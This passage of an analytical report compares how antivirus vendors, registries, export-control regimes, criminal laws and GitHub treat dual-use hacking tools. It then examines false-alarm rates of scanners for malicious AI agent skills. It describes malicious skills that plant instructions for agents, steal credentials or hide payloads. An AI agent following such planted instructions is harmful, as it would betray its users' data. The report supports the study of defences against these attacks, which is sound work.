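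Fortra's estimate of an 80% fall in unauthorised copies is harder to interpret, because Fortra has a commercial interest in the result and fewer copies need not mean equally fewer attacks. Outside measurements suggest a smaller change in Cobalt Strike's standing among attackers. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks malicious servers, found that Cobalt Strike accounted for two thirds of command-and-control servers in 2024. The company's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reported that Cobalt Strike's share had declined but that it was still the dominant offensive security tool, while use of RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell was growing. Both accounts could be true, since the number of copies may have dropped sharply from a very high level and some attackers may have switched tools.

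Fortra's method also requires a vendor who controls who gets the product. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports on an AI hacking framework that spread after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers found 8,427 exposed control consoles, counted by internet address, and about 90% of them first appeared after the removal. The count does not measure how many of their operators had permission to attack anything.

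### Package registries want fewer alarms

Antivirus software can let a computer's owner decide what to do with flagged software, but a package registry, from which programmers download ready-made components, decides for all its users. For *Bad Snakes* (2023), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed administrators of PyPI, the main registry for Python. The administrators considered even a 0.1% false-positive rate too high because the registry receives so many new releases.

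The scanners that Vu and colleagues tested fell far short of this standard. Their false-positive rates at the time ranged from 15% to 97%, and raising the thresholds to reduce false alarms left them detecting too little to be useful. PyPI relied instead on outside security researchers, who ran their own scans, discarded the false alarms and reported the rest.

PyPI has since made mistakes easier to reverse. In 2024 it introduced a quarantine that lets administrators block installation of a suspicious project while they investigate, and restore it if the report was wrong. ClawHub, the registry for agent skills, also has a middle verdict, which Koc and colleagues list as "suspicious", between "clean" and "malicious". A quarantine is only temporary, however, and administrators must still choose between restoring a password-dumping package and deleting it. They can read its code, but they have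 no client to ask whether its use is authorized.

### What administrators have to decide

Antivirus software has an advantage over registries because it runs on the machine under attack, and the owner of that machine is the person whose permission matters. If the password skill runs on a company laptop, the company's administrator can look up whether a test is under way. The third category let vendors report WinVNC or a password utility without removing it from the thousands of offices that rely on it, and left the decision to someone who could find out whether its use was authorized.

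It also gave administrators more work, because they have to know which tools their colleagues use, read the warnings and keep a record of who may run what. Axelsson's concern about false alarms applies here, since an administrator who has dismissed fifty warnings about the company's own remote-support program may dismiss the one about an intruder's copy. Home users and small offices have no administrator, and many will not know whether they meant to install a remote-administration tool.

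Where a vendor blocks hacktools outright, as Microsoft does, testers need an exception. Microsoft's antivirus lets an administrator exclude files or folders from scanning. A tester can then keep Mimikatz in an excluded folder on his own laptop, but files that anyone else saves there won't be scanned either. An exception tied to a file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, is safer, but it stops working when the tester updates the tool.

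An intruder who already has administrator rights can also use the override, either by adding an exclusion or by dismissing the warning before the owner sees it. Companies can limit this by managing the settings from a central server and recording every change, so that an intruder who controls one laptop can't approve his own tools. Family computers rarely have such a server, so the warning goes to whoever is controlling the computer, who may be the intruder.

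## How have export controls, criminal law and platform rules defined a hacking tool?

An administrator who sees a riskware warning can ask a colleague whether a test is under way, but lawmakers have to write rules years in advance for programs and people they will never see. Several lawmakers began by describing the hacking tool. After security workers pointed out that the descriptions covered other things too, the lawmakers added conditions about who receives the tool and how that person intends to use it.

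### Wassenaar's "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, including the United States and Russia, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the members extended the lists to "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling governments spyware that could take over a dissident's phone or computer.

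A program has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox that confines a program to one part of the machine. Second, it must extract data, alter data, or divert another program from its "standard execution path" to make it run instructions from outside. A note exempts debuggers, which let programmers stop and inspect a running program, as well as reverse-engineering tools and software that runs virtual machines.

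The Wassenaar Arrangement's members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They chose not to control intrusion software itself. According to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research … At Risk*, the apparent reason was that controlling malware would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples.

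But researchers and testers also depend on products that Wassenaar did control. Exploit frameworks such as Metasploit generate and deliver exploits, many of which meet both conditions because they defeat a countermeasure and then make the target run the attacker's code. A detailed vulnerability report looks like technology for developing intrusion software, since it explains where a flaw is and how to use it.

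Bratus and colleagues argued that the controls would also cover fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to find out what makes it fail. Early fuzzers stopped at the crash and found more crashes than anyone could investigate. Newer tools go on to build a working exploit, which proves that a bug is dangerous, so the vendor knows to fix it first. The exemption for debuggers did not reassure Bratus and colleagues, because it covers finished products. If a developer released only the component that interrupts a program and takes control of it, a judge might not accept it as a debugger.

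Bratus and colleagues also say that Microsoft's Detours library fits the definition of intrusion software, but this example is less convincing. Detours rewrites the functions of a running program in memory. Developers use it to debug and patch software, and malware authors use it to insert their own code. It clearly meets the definition's second condition, but Microsoft did not obviously design it to evade monitoring or defeat protection, as the first requires. They answer that "defeat" has no settled meaning. A tool that patches running software, for instance, may have to locate code that the operating system has deliberately placed at unpredictable addresses.

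In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Bratus argues that defining a technological capability without reference to intent fails for software, although it spares officials from judging motives. He and his colleagues had instead proposed controlling "exfiltration software", roughly defined as software designed to send out data without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This would exempt fuzzers and Detours, which need not send anything. But because the definition depends on permission, if the password skill sent its results to the operator, it would count as exfiltration software when the thief used it but not when the tester did.

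Participants in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to control large commercial surveillance systems and other software for spreading and running intrusion software, not the exploits that researchers use. But a licensing officer has to apply the text as written. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, written from the supporters' side, acknowledges the difficulty of finding wording broad enough to catch variants of a surveillance product but specific enough to leave other software alone.

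There is still a good case for the controls. A company that sells spyware to an interior ministry knows its customer, and a licence requirement lets an official refuse the sale. Bratus and colleagues shared the aim and wrote that the evidence linking surveillance to persecution was growing. A licence requirement is also milder than a ban, so a false positive may mean only an application and a delay. A large vendor can handle these more easily than a researcher who needs to warn a foreign company about a flaw today.

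### The American proposal of 2015

Members put Wassenaar's lists into effect through national rules. The American draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), confirmed the researchers' reading. In it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with a narrow exception mainly for the US government's own needs.

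The bureau planned to treat some licence applications favourably, such as those for sales to commercial partners in allied countries, but to presumptively deny those for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed. Testers who imitate advanced attackers may need both.

For other products, the bureau estimated that an application would take 58 minutes. That figure leaves out the wait for an answer and how often a researcher might need a licence. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a researcher might have needed permission to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office.

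The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the draft covered more than it was meant to, burdened legitimate business and could cripple research. Bratus (2015) wrote that the draft would directly affect his work and that the bureau's published clarifications had not fixed its breadth or ambiguity. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* also found that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

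### From the item to the recipient

The US government dropped the draft and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The Federal Register (2021) describes three changes that the members published in December 2017. They replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and products limited to basic software updates.

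This last exemption depends on purpose and recipient. Vulnerability disclosure means trying to resolve a flaw by reporting it to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. A researcher can therefore send an exploit write-up to the software's vendor without a licence, but may need one to sell the same write-up to a foreign broker.

In October 2021 the Commerce Department issued a new rule. Its stated purpose was to keep American companies from "fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021). The rule kept Wassenaar's definition of the controlled items and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that permits most exports without an application.

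ACE is unavailable for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It is also generally unavailable for government customers in a long list of other countries, and for private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. In countries on the shorter list, banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies can still receive intrusion tools under ACE, and other private customers can receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. An exporter can therefore send a product to a bank in Shanghai without a licence, but would usually need one to send the same product to a private security firm there.

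Whoever the customer is, exporters also can't use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item against an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Like an AI safety screen, an exporter may have no way to check whether the use will be authorized. A testing firm often buys its tools before it signs contracts for the jobs where it will use them, so the seller can usually judge only what kind of customer the firm is.

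The department estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of newly controlled intrusion items would qualify for ACE, and about 50, just under 5%, would need a licence application. The 2015 draft would have required a licence for nearly all such shipments. The estimate is rough because officials extrapolated it from general trade statistics, and it omits researchers who stay silent because they are unsure whether they need a licence. Even so, it suggests that a government can remove much of the burden by checking the recipient, with little change to its description of the tool.

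These export rules also exempt software that its authors have published for anyone to obtain. Mimikatz, which anyone can download, therefore needs no licence, while a commercial product like Cobalt Strike may need one even though its maker vets the buyers. The exemption is practical because a licence can do little about a program that is already on the public internet, but it means that the controls apply mainly to sellers who could identify their customers anyway.

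The Federal Register (2022) records far fewer comments on the new rule, 12 in all. One company objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them, and said this could discourage "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The department agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because people acting for those governments could otherwise obtain the tools. Several commenters asked when a seller has "reason to know" of misuse, and the department referred them to its general guidance on knowing one's customer.

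The final rule also closed a loophole. Products with encryption functions fall under a separate licence exception, so an exporter could have avoided the restriction on unauthorised use by adding encryption to an intrusion tool. The rule applied the same restriction to penetration tools under that exception. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the official online text, showed no amendment after May 2022.

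### Three tests in criminal law

An exporter has to predict what a customer will do, whereas a criminal court can ask what a particular defendant intended. The three laws below all rely on intention, but they give very different weight to the tool's design.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, requires parties to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as illegal access. The person must also intend that somebody will use the program to commit such an offence. The article excludes liability where the purpose is something else, such as authorised testing.

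The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation, describes the word "primarily" as a compromise. The drafters had considered covering only devices made exclusively for crime, but they thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a device had no other purpose. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use devices.

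Germany implemented this obligation in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code, which omits the word "primarily". It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The government first said that the law covered any program with crime as one of its objective purposes, a reading that could have included many security tools. After the upper house objected, the government said that the law did not cover dual-use tools.

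In September 2007, the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against Germany's federal IT security office. According to Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), the complaint concerned the office's promotion of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One managed a penetration-testing company that used dual-use tools and also collected malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students tools such as Nmap and assumed that a few of them would misuse the tools. The third was a Linux user with Nmap on his computer. In its order *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court refused to hear their complaints because the law did not threaten what they did, and this finding gave them most of the protection they wanted.

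The court held that somebody must have developed or modified the program intending to use it to commit the offences, and that this intention must be objectively visible. It could show in the program itself, or in distribution and advertising that clearly aim at illegal use. A program that is merely suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, does not meet the test. Nothing suggested that Nmap did, so the professor and the Linux user did not risk prosecution.

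The manager's malware, by contrast, had an origin that suggested it was written for crime. He was still not liable, because section 202c also considers the defendant's state of mind. The defendant must be preparing an offence, which most legal scholars took to include expecting and accepting that somebody will use the program for crime. The manager's clients had agreed to his tests, so he had no offence in mind. Under the BVerfG's reading, a tester may even obtain malware from a dubious forum whose other visitors are probably criminals.

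The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which it is used. The court instead judged purpose by the developer's intention. That test would favour Delpy, given why he wrote Mimikatz, no matter how many thieves use it later. Prosecutors can still charge the thieves with breaking in.

British law tests a person's intent or belief rather than the tool's design. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an article *intending* it to be used for a computer offence, or by supplying one *believing that it is likely* to be so used. Obtaining an article is also an offence if the person intends to use it for a computer offence or obtains it with a view to its being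 supplied for one.

The test of likelihood is awkward for anyone who distributes a dual-use tool widely. Suppose the Berlin professor had taught in Britain and given Nmap to 100 students, each with an independent 1% chance of using it for a crime. The chance that at least one of them would do so is about 63%. The Act does not specify whether the 1% or the 63% matters. Prosecutors in England and Wales are advised to consider whether the article was made solely for offences, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely it is used for lawful work. Those are sensible questions, but they leave a tester relying on prosecutors' judgement for a protection that the German court found in the statute.

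### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021, attackers were exploiting a group of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and many organisations had not yet installed the fixes. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang published code on GitHub that demonstrated an attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours, citing its rule against exploits for recently disclosed flaws that attackers were exploiting.

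Some researchers objected that defenders learn from such code and that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products. Others thought the removal was reasonable while so many servers were still exposed. GitHub published a draft policy in April and asked for comments. Critics worried that the draft would let GitHub remove any exploit that someone later abused.

GitHub's final policy, from June 2021, explicitly allows dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. GitHub says it assumes good intentions behind such projects. It forbids using the platform to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware or hosting an attack's control server. It also asks project authors to describe any potentially harmful content and give a contact for complaints.

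GitHub kept an exception for cases like the Exchange exploit. If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, it can restrict access to that copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and remove the project only as a last resort. An exploit can therefore become restricted without any change to its code. Like the antivirus vendors' warnings, a login requirement inconveniences legitimate users less than a ban, although it probably stops few determined attackers.

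### Recent attempts to regulate the market

Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously. They also found historical parallels to the Wassenaar dispute. Governments have since put more effort into regulating the companies that sell intrusion tools and the agencies that buy them. In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks between states, companies and civil society about commercial hacking capabilities, including spyware and hackers for hire. In April 2025, the talks produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than twenty governments supported.

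The process accepts that these capabilities have legitimate uses and asks for accountability, precision, oversight and transparency in how states use them and regulate the market. This approach avoids having to decide whether a fuzzer is a weapon, but it is of limited use to an automated screen because the relevant evidence is about a vendor's customers and a government's conduct. The code is not binding, so a state that wants to buy spyware to use against journalists can ignore it.

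Criminal law has changed less. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, repeats the Budapest Convention's design test almost word for word and keeps its protection for authorised testing. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Such a defence would help people who probe systems without permission but might do little for someone accused of supplying a tool.

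The rules rely on the following evidence. A dash means that the rule has no express test of that kind.

| Rule | Design | Marketing | Recipient | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 2013 | Evades or defeats protection, and takes data or diverts a program | – | – | – |
| US rule with ACE | Wassenaar's definition, as amended in 2017 | – | Country, government ties, type of business | What the exporter knows about unauthorised use |
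| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Primarily for an offence | – | – | Intended offence; authorised testing exempt |
| UK, section 3A | Any article | – | – | Intended or, for suppliers, believed likely |
| Germany, section 202c | Developer's criminal purpose, if visible in the program | Can reveal that purpose | – | Offence the defendant is preparing |
| GitHub, 2021 | – | – | – | Direct support for attacks, or very widespread abuse |
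| Pall Mall code, 2025 | – | – | Vendors' customers | How states use the tools |

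## How often do agent-skill scanners flag legitimate security tools?

A marketplace's skill scanner lacks the evidence about customers and uses that the newer export rules rely on, so it can assess a penetration-testing skill only by its files. In one sample studied by Liu and colleagues, SkillScan flagged two thirds of the security skills, and most of the flagged ones looked legitimate when the researchers reviewed them. Scanners with stricter thresholds flag far fewer skills overall, but security tools still account for many of their alarms.

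### SkillScan and security skills

SkillScan flagged 26.1% of the 31,132 skills that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of these flags do not suggest an attack. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying the exact version of a software component. One in five flagged skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers consider a strong sign of malice. But these patterns include reading stored passwords, which a password-auditing skill has to do.

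The researchers sorted a sample of 1,218 skills by purpose. SkillScan flagged 60 of the 89 skills for security work and *red teams*, which imitate attackers on a client's behalf. This 67.4% rate was the highest of any category; the rate was 54.5% for system administration and 19.4% for documentation. The researchers reviewed 60 flagged security skills and judged that 41 (68.3%) behaved like legitimate tools. The other 19 showed signs of real problems, such as misleading descriptions or hidden data transfers.

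Liu and colleagues did not calculate a false-positive rate for security skills, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. If all 29 security skills that SkillScan passed were legitimate, the sample had 70 legitimate security skills, and SkillScan flagged 41 of them, or 59%. The rate would be higher if some of the 29 were not legitimate. Across all benign skills in the study's separate validation set, the false-positive rate was 5.8%, about a tenth as high.

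The 59% is probably too high for security skills in general, because the researchers deliberately included many skills with scripts, which SkillScan flags more often. With only 70 skills, chance alone could also move the estimate by about 11 points either way. Still, the gap between this estimate and the average rate is large enough that a penetration tester can learn very little from the average.

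Liu and colleagues also calculated that 21.4% of the security skills had real problems. This is below the 26.1% of all skills that SkillScan flagged, although they describe it as above the average for the marketplaces. The comparison is unfair because they did not remove legitimate tools from the other categories.

The study's error analysis gives a "false positive rate" of 13.3%, but that is the share of alarms that were false. An appendix reports that SkillScan passed 94.2% of benign skills, which is consistent with a false positive rate of 5.8%. A marketplace that relied on the 13.3% figure would expect SkillScan to flag more than twice as many legitimate skills as it actually would.

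Four of the eight false alarms were security or red-team skills. When the researchers excluded all such skills, precision rose from 86.7% to 90.6%, while recall stayed at about 82%. Removing only the four false alarms would have raised precision to 92.9% (52 correct alarms out of 56). The smaller rise implies that the excluded skills included some that SkillScan had rightly flagged. A marketplace that exempted security skills from scanning would have let those through.

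The sample is too small to establish even that rise. Liu and colleagues report a margin of error of 4.7 points for precision, which matches a calculation based on all 200 skills. But precision depends only on the 60 flagged skills, and applying their method to those gives a range of about 76% to 93%. The corresponding range for the false-positive rate is 3% to 11%.

### Running the skills

Running a skill can show whether a suspicious line of code executes or where it sends data. Liu and colleagues ran 25 skills in isolated containers while recording network traffic and file access. They chose skills with high-severity patterns, clear signs of credential access or data theft, and a confidence score of at least 85% from the scanner's language model. They confirmed malicious behaviour in 18, had inconclusive results for four, and classed three as false positives. All three were security skills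 that legitimately needed to read credentials for penetration testing.

A successful credential read was one of the behaviours that counted as confirmation. A password-auditing skill that works properly also reads credentials, so a record of that behaviour could not have cleared the three skills, and more accurate monitoring would not change this. The researchers presumably relied on what the skills were for.

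This test deserves limited weight. It covered only 25 skills that SkillScan had already flagged with confidence, so the three errors are 12% of those flags, not a false-positive rate. The researchers also say in the study's ethics statement that they did not execute potentially malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with the test.

The later study by Liu, Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion with far more data. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers that held fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 triggered an indicator, for example by sending the bait to an outside address or making an undocumented connection. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed only 157 as malicious.

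The behavioural indicators alone would therefore have had a precision of 21%. Most of the false alarms came from harmless security tools, so these tools caused at least 40% of all behavioural alarms. Running the skills reduced the number that people had to review by more than four fifths, but reviewers still had to read the code and compare each skill's documentation with its behaviour to clear the security tools.

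### Three precision figures for the same alarms

A scanner's precision can also change even when the scanner stays the same. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scanner called Locate-and-Judge, which divides a skill's text into short pieces, such as paragraphs and code blocks. A small language model reads the skill, and the scanner ranks the pieces by how much of the model's *attention* each receives. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how strongly each word influences the model's output. A more capable model then reads the top five pieces and estimates how likely each is to contain a malicious instruction. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, the scanner flags the skill.

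Etteib and colleagues reason that an agent will follow a planted instruction only if the instruction attracts attention. Their scanner reads only five pieces of each skill, so judging 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost about $34. They set its threshold to give no false alarms on their calibration data. In a further laboratory test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 120 benign skills but caught only 11 of 21 malicious ones.

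The marketplaces produced a more complicated result. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and sorted them into four groups:

- 131 malicious skills
- 80 offensive or dual-use skills, meaning tools for security research or red teams that do not attack the agent or its user
- 27 false alarms
- 121 disputed skills, on which the reviewers did not agree

The 359 evidently include flags from a second scanner, since 22 of the malicious skills were caught only by that scanner. It used the same judging model to read each skill in full. Where the study gives enough detail to check, leaving out the second scanner's extra flags makes little difference. Locate-and-Judge alone had 109 confirmed catches and 23 false alarms, a precision of 83% excluding the dual-use and disputed skills.

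Precision depends heavily on how the 80 disputed dual-use skills are counted. The first column of figures below leaves them out and uses only the 238 decided cases. The other two columns include them and show the lowest and highest precision possible.

| Dual-use skills count as | Decided cases only | All disputed skills harmless | All disputed skills malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 55% | 36% | 70% |
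| Neither (left out) | 83% | 47% | 90% |
| Catches | 89% | 59% | 92% |

A registry that bans offensive tools would treat the 80 flags as correct and use the last row. A registry that wants penetration testers to find their tools there would use the first. The middle row shows how well the scanner separates attacks from skills unrelated to offensive work.

Etteib and colleagues report the 83% and the 89% but not the 55%. They define a malicious skill as one that would harm the user who installs it, that user's environment, or the agent's intended operation, and they say the 80 dual-use skills pose no such threat to the agent or user. Under that definition, flagging these skills is an error, and the 55% is the most consistent figure. Their practical argument for flagging them is that a harmless-looking skill can tell the agent to download an openly dangerous one as the last stage of an attack.

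Some of the 131 malicious labels are also debatable. In 49 cases the malice was obvious, for example from the skill's name. The researchers suspect that skills with words like "stealer" in their titles were distributed for testing. If all 49 were test tools and counted as dual-use, precision in the strictest case would fall from 55% to 34%. The other 82 hid a harmful payload behind an ordinary function, so they are much less likely to be legitimate tools.

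The 121 disputed skills are a third of all the flags, so leaving them out could change the measured precision more than any improvement to the scanner. The study does not report which labels the reviewers disagreed about. Precision would be affected if they disagreed about whether a skill was a weapon or a testing tool, but not if they disagreed only about whether it was openly or covertly malicious. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is "genuinely ambiguous" for offensive security tools and that other reviewers could get a different precision. If many of the disputed skills were such tools, the precision figure would exclude the skills that are hardest to classify.

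The description of the review does not help settle this. It states that discussion resolved disagreements, but also that the 121 remained disputed. An unfilled placeholder appears where the measure of agreement between the two reviewers should be.

Few ordinary users would notice these errors, because the scanners wrongly flagged only about 0.17% of legitimate skills even if every dual-use, disputed and harmless flag was a mistake. The rate for security tools is unknown because nobody counted how many were in the collection. If security tools made up 7% of the collection, as in the SkillScan sample, the 80 dual-use flags would cover less than 1% of them. If they made up only 1%, the flags would cover about 6% of them. Both estimates are far below SkillScan's 59%, but the laboratory test suggests that the strict threshold also lets about half the malicious skills through.

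### When the highest scores go to security tools

Some scanners score each skill, and one would hope that the highest scores went to the clearest attacks. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, found mostly legitimate security tools there instead. Their scanner uses no language model. It gives each skill a score from 0 to 100 based on five checks:

- how many dangerous commands the skill contains
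- whether its text has unusual statistical properties that suggest hidden code
- whether sensitive data could travel from a file to the network
- whether it combines software libraries in unusual ways
- whether its code does things that its description omits

The researchers scored 138,133 skills and flagged the 1.75% that reached 25 points. They had chosen that threshold partly to keep the share low, so the 1.75% is not an estimate of how many skills are dangerous. Most of the top-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate products, such as penetration-testing tools and antivirus scanners. These products need many of the same commands, network connections and password locations as an attack, so an effective security tool can score higher than a crude attempt at theft.

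Chen and colleagues do not report how many top-scoring skills they inspected. Only about six skills scored 70 or more, and roughly 400 scored between 45 and 69, so they could have inspected a handful or several hundred. The finding is good evidence that security tools reach the top of the ranking, but it can't show what share of the 2,414 flagged skills are security tools.

The researchers propose automatically blocking skills that score above a high threshold, such as 45 points, and sending less suspicious ones to a language model for review. If the top scores belong mostly to legitimate security tools, this system would block those tools without review. Reviewing the highest scorers as well would add little work, since the whole collection has only about 400 of them.

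The researchers scanned only the main instruction file of each skill in the full collection. They did not download the accompanying scripts, where they expect most malicious code to be. A smaller test, which included some scripts, used 2,000 real benign skills and 266 malicious ones. The researchers made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real ones. Precision in this test was 63.4% and recall was 62.4%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4.8%. A second set of results, from five-fold cross-validation, has almost the same recall but a precision of 89.4%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. The researchers do not explain the difference.

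Not all scanners make this mistake with security content. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that, among 455 benign skills, those its scanner flagged contained words such as "credential" and "payload" no more often than those it passed. Those words also appear in ordinary skills that log in to a service, so the result does not measure how the scanner treats penetration-testing tools, but it does suggest that designers can avoid a simple bias against security vocabulary. *SkillGate* likewise traced most of its false alarms to encoded text in code examples and documentation.

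### Who labels the skills

Every precision figure above depends on people's judgments about which skills are malicious, and those people often had an interest in the result. Two members of Etteib's team labelled the skills their own scanner had flagged. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the two reviewers had also written the patterns that selected the suspicious skills. This overlap is understandable because labelling requires expertise and takes a long time. But reviewers may look harder for malice when they know a scanner has flagged a skill, and those who helped build the scanner benefit from finding it.

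Liu, Chen and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills to the registries, and the maintainers removed every one. The removals are independent evidence for the malicious labels, although a cautious maintainer might remove a reported skill without being certain it was malicious. They are not evidence for the harmless labels, because the researchers did not ask maintainers to review the security tools that the researchers had cleared.

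The study's two researchers also reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 93.2% as dormant malware whose trigger had not fired. Taken literally, that would mean roughly 3,850 malicious skills beyond the 157 confirmed, and a base rate of about 4% instead of 0.16%. Elsewhere they describe the dormant skills more cautiously, as potential threats. A scanner that flagged all of the dormant skills could have very high precision if they count as malicious and very low precision if they don't.

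Precision also depends on the categories available to reviewers. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills, and its reviewers had to label each of 620 flagged skills as malicious or not. They confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%. Any dual-use tool among the 620 had to receive one of those two labels, so this figure cannot fairly be compared with any of the three for Locate-and-Judge.

*MalSkills* also shows why laboratory rates may not apply to real marketplaces. The scanner's false-positive rate was 5% on a test set of 100 benign skills. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500 skills in the registries, but it wrongly flagged only 220. According to the study, nobody can compute the real rate without knowing how many malicious skills the scanner missed. But because malicious skills are so rare, the rate must be close to 0.15% unless reviewers wrongly confirmed many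 of the 400 skills as malicious. The number of missed skills has a much larger effect on recall, which remains unknown.

Other researchers have made more limited claims because there are no agreed labels. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results as alerts because no reliable collection of known malicious skills exists. Koc and colleagues call their dataset's labels automated verdicts and report that scanners rarely flag the same skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not measured malicious intent and dangerous capability separately for the same marketplace. Unless the two are measured separately, a powerful testing tool can receive the same label as a skill built to steal.

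To measure directly how often scanners flag legitimate security skills, researchers could draw a random sample of skills that advertise security work, whether or not a scanner had flagged them. Outside penetration testers could then judge which skills are legitimate before seeing any scanner's verdict. If the true rate were near SkillScan's 59%, about 370 legitimate skills would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

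## How many of the scanners' false alarms are avoidable?

Scanners flag security tools more readily than other skills, but they also flag many skills that have nothing to do with hacking. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examines audits of roughly 84,500 ClawHub skills, and NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of them. Even if 4% of the skills were malicious, which is the highest of the base rates above, more than nine in ten of those warnings would be about skills that are not malicious.

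The same study tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets, then traced the wrong verdicts to their causes. The worst scanner could have avoided most of its false alarms on those skills without missing more attacks. But the researchers had removed the doubtful skills beforehand, so the test is much weaker evidence about the false-positive floor.

### How the scanners reach a verdict

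Two of the six scanners use only rules. ClawHub's own engine searches the files for suspicious patterns, gives each match a severity, and labels the skill "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". The community project skillscan-security also flags combinations, such as code that reads a secret and contacts the network. It blocks a skill if the combined score reaches 70 or if any blocking rule matches.

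Two hybrid scanners combine rules with a language model but use the model differently. In Cisco's skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove anything the rules found, so adding it raised the false-positive rate from 12.0% to about 17%, whichever model the researchers used. In SkillSpector, the model reviews all findings against the file and drops those it can't confirm. SkillSpector's rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with the open-weight model Qwen3.6 but rose to 22.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which added more false findings than it removed.

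The last two scanners are agents. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has a model explore the files, compare the code with the skill's description, and then review its own findings. Each remaining finding lowers a safety score that starts at 100, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or less as a block. The other agent, skill-vetter, is a skill, a written procedure for a coding agent to read every file and judge whether the permissions a skill requests suit its purpose.

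| Scanner | Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine | Rules | 0% | 7.4% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 50.4% | 85.1% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 12.0% | 36.1% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 17.8% | 95.1% |
| SkillSpector | Rules | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and DeepSeek-V4 | 10.3% | 85.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 86.1% |
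| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 6.3% | 93.0% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 94.6% |

ClawHub's engine had a false-positive rate of zero because it blocked almost nothing. The rate also excludes any legitimate skills the engine called "suspicious", because only a "malicious" verdict counted as a block.

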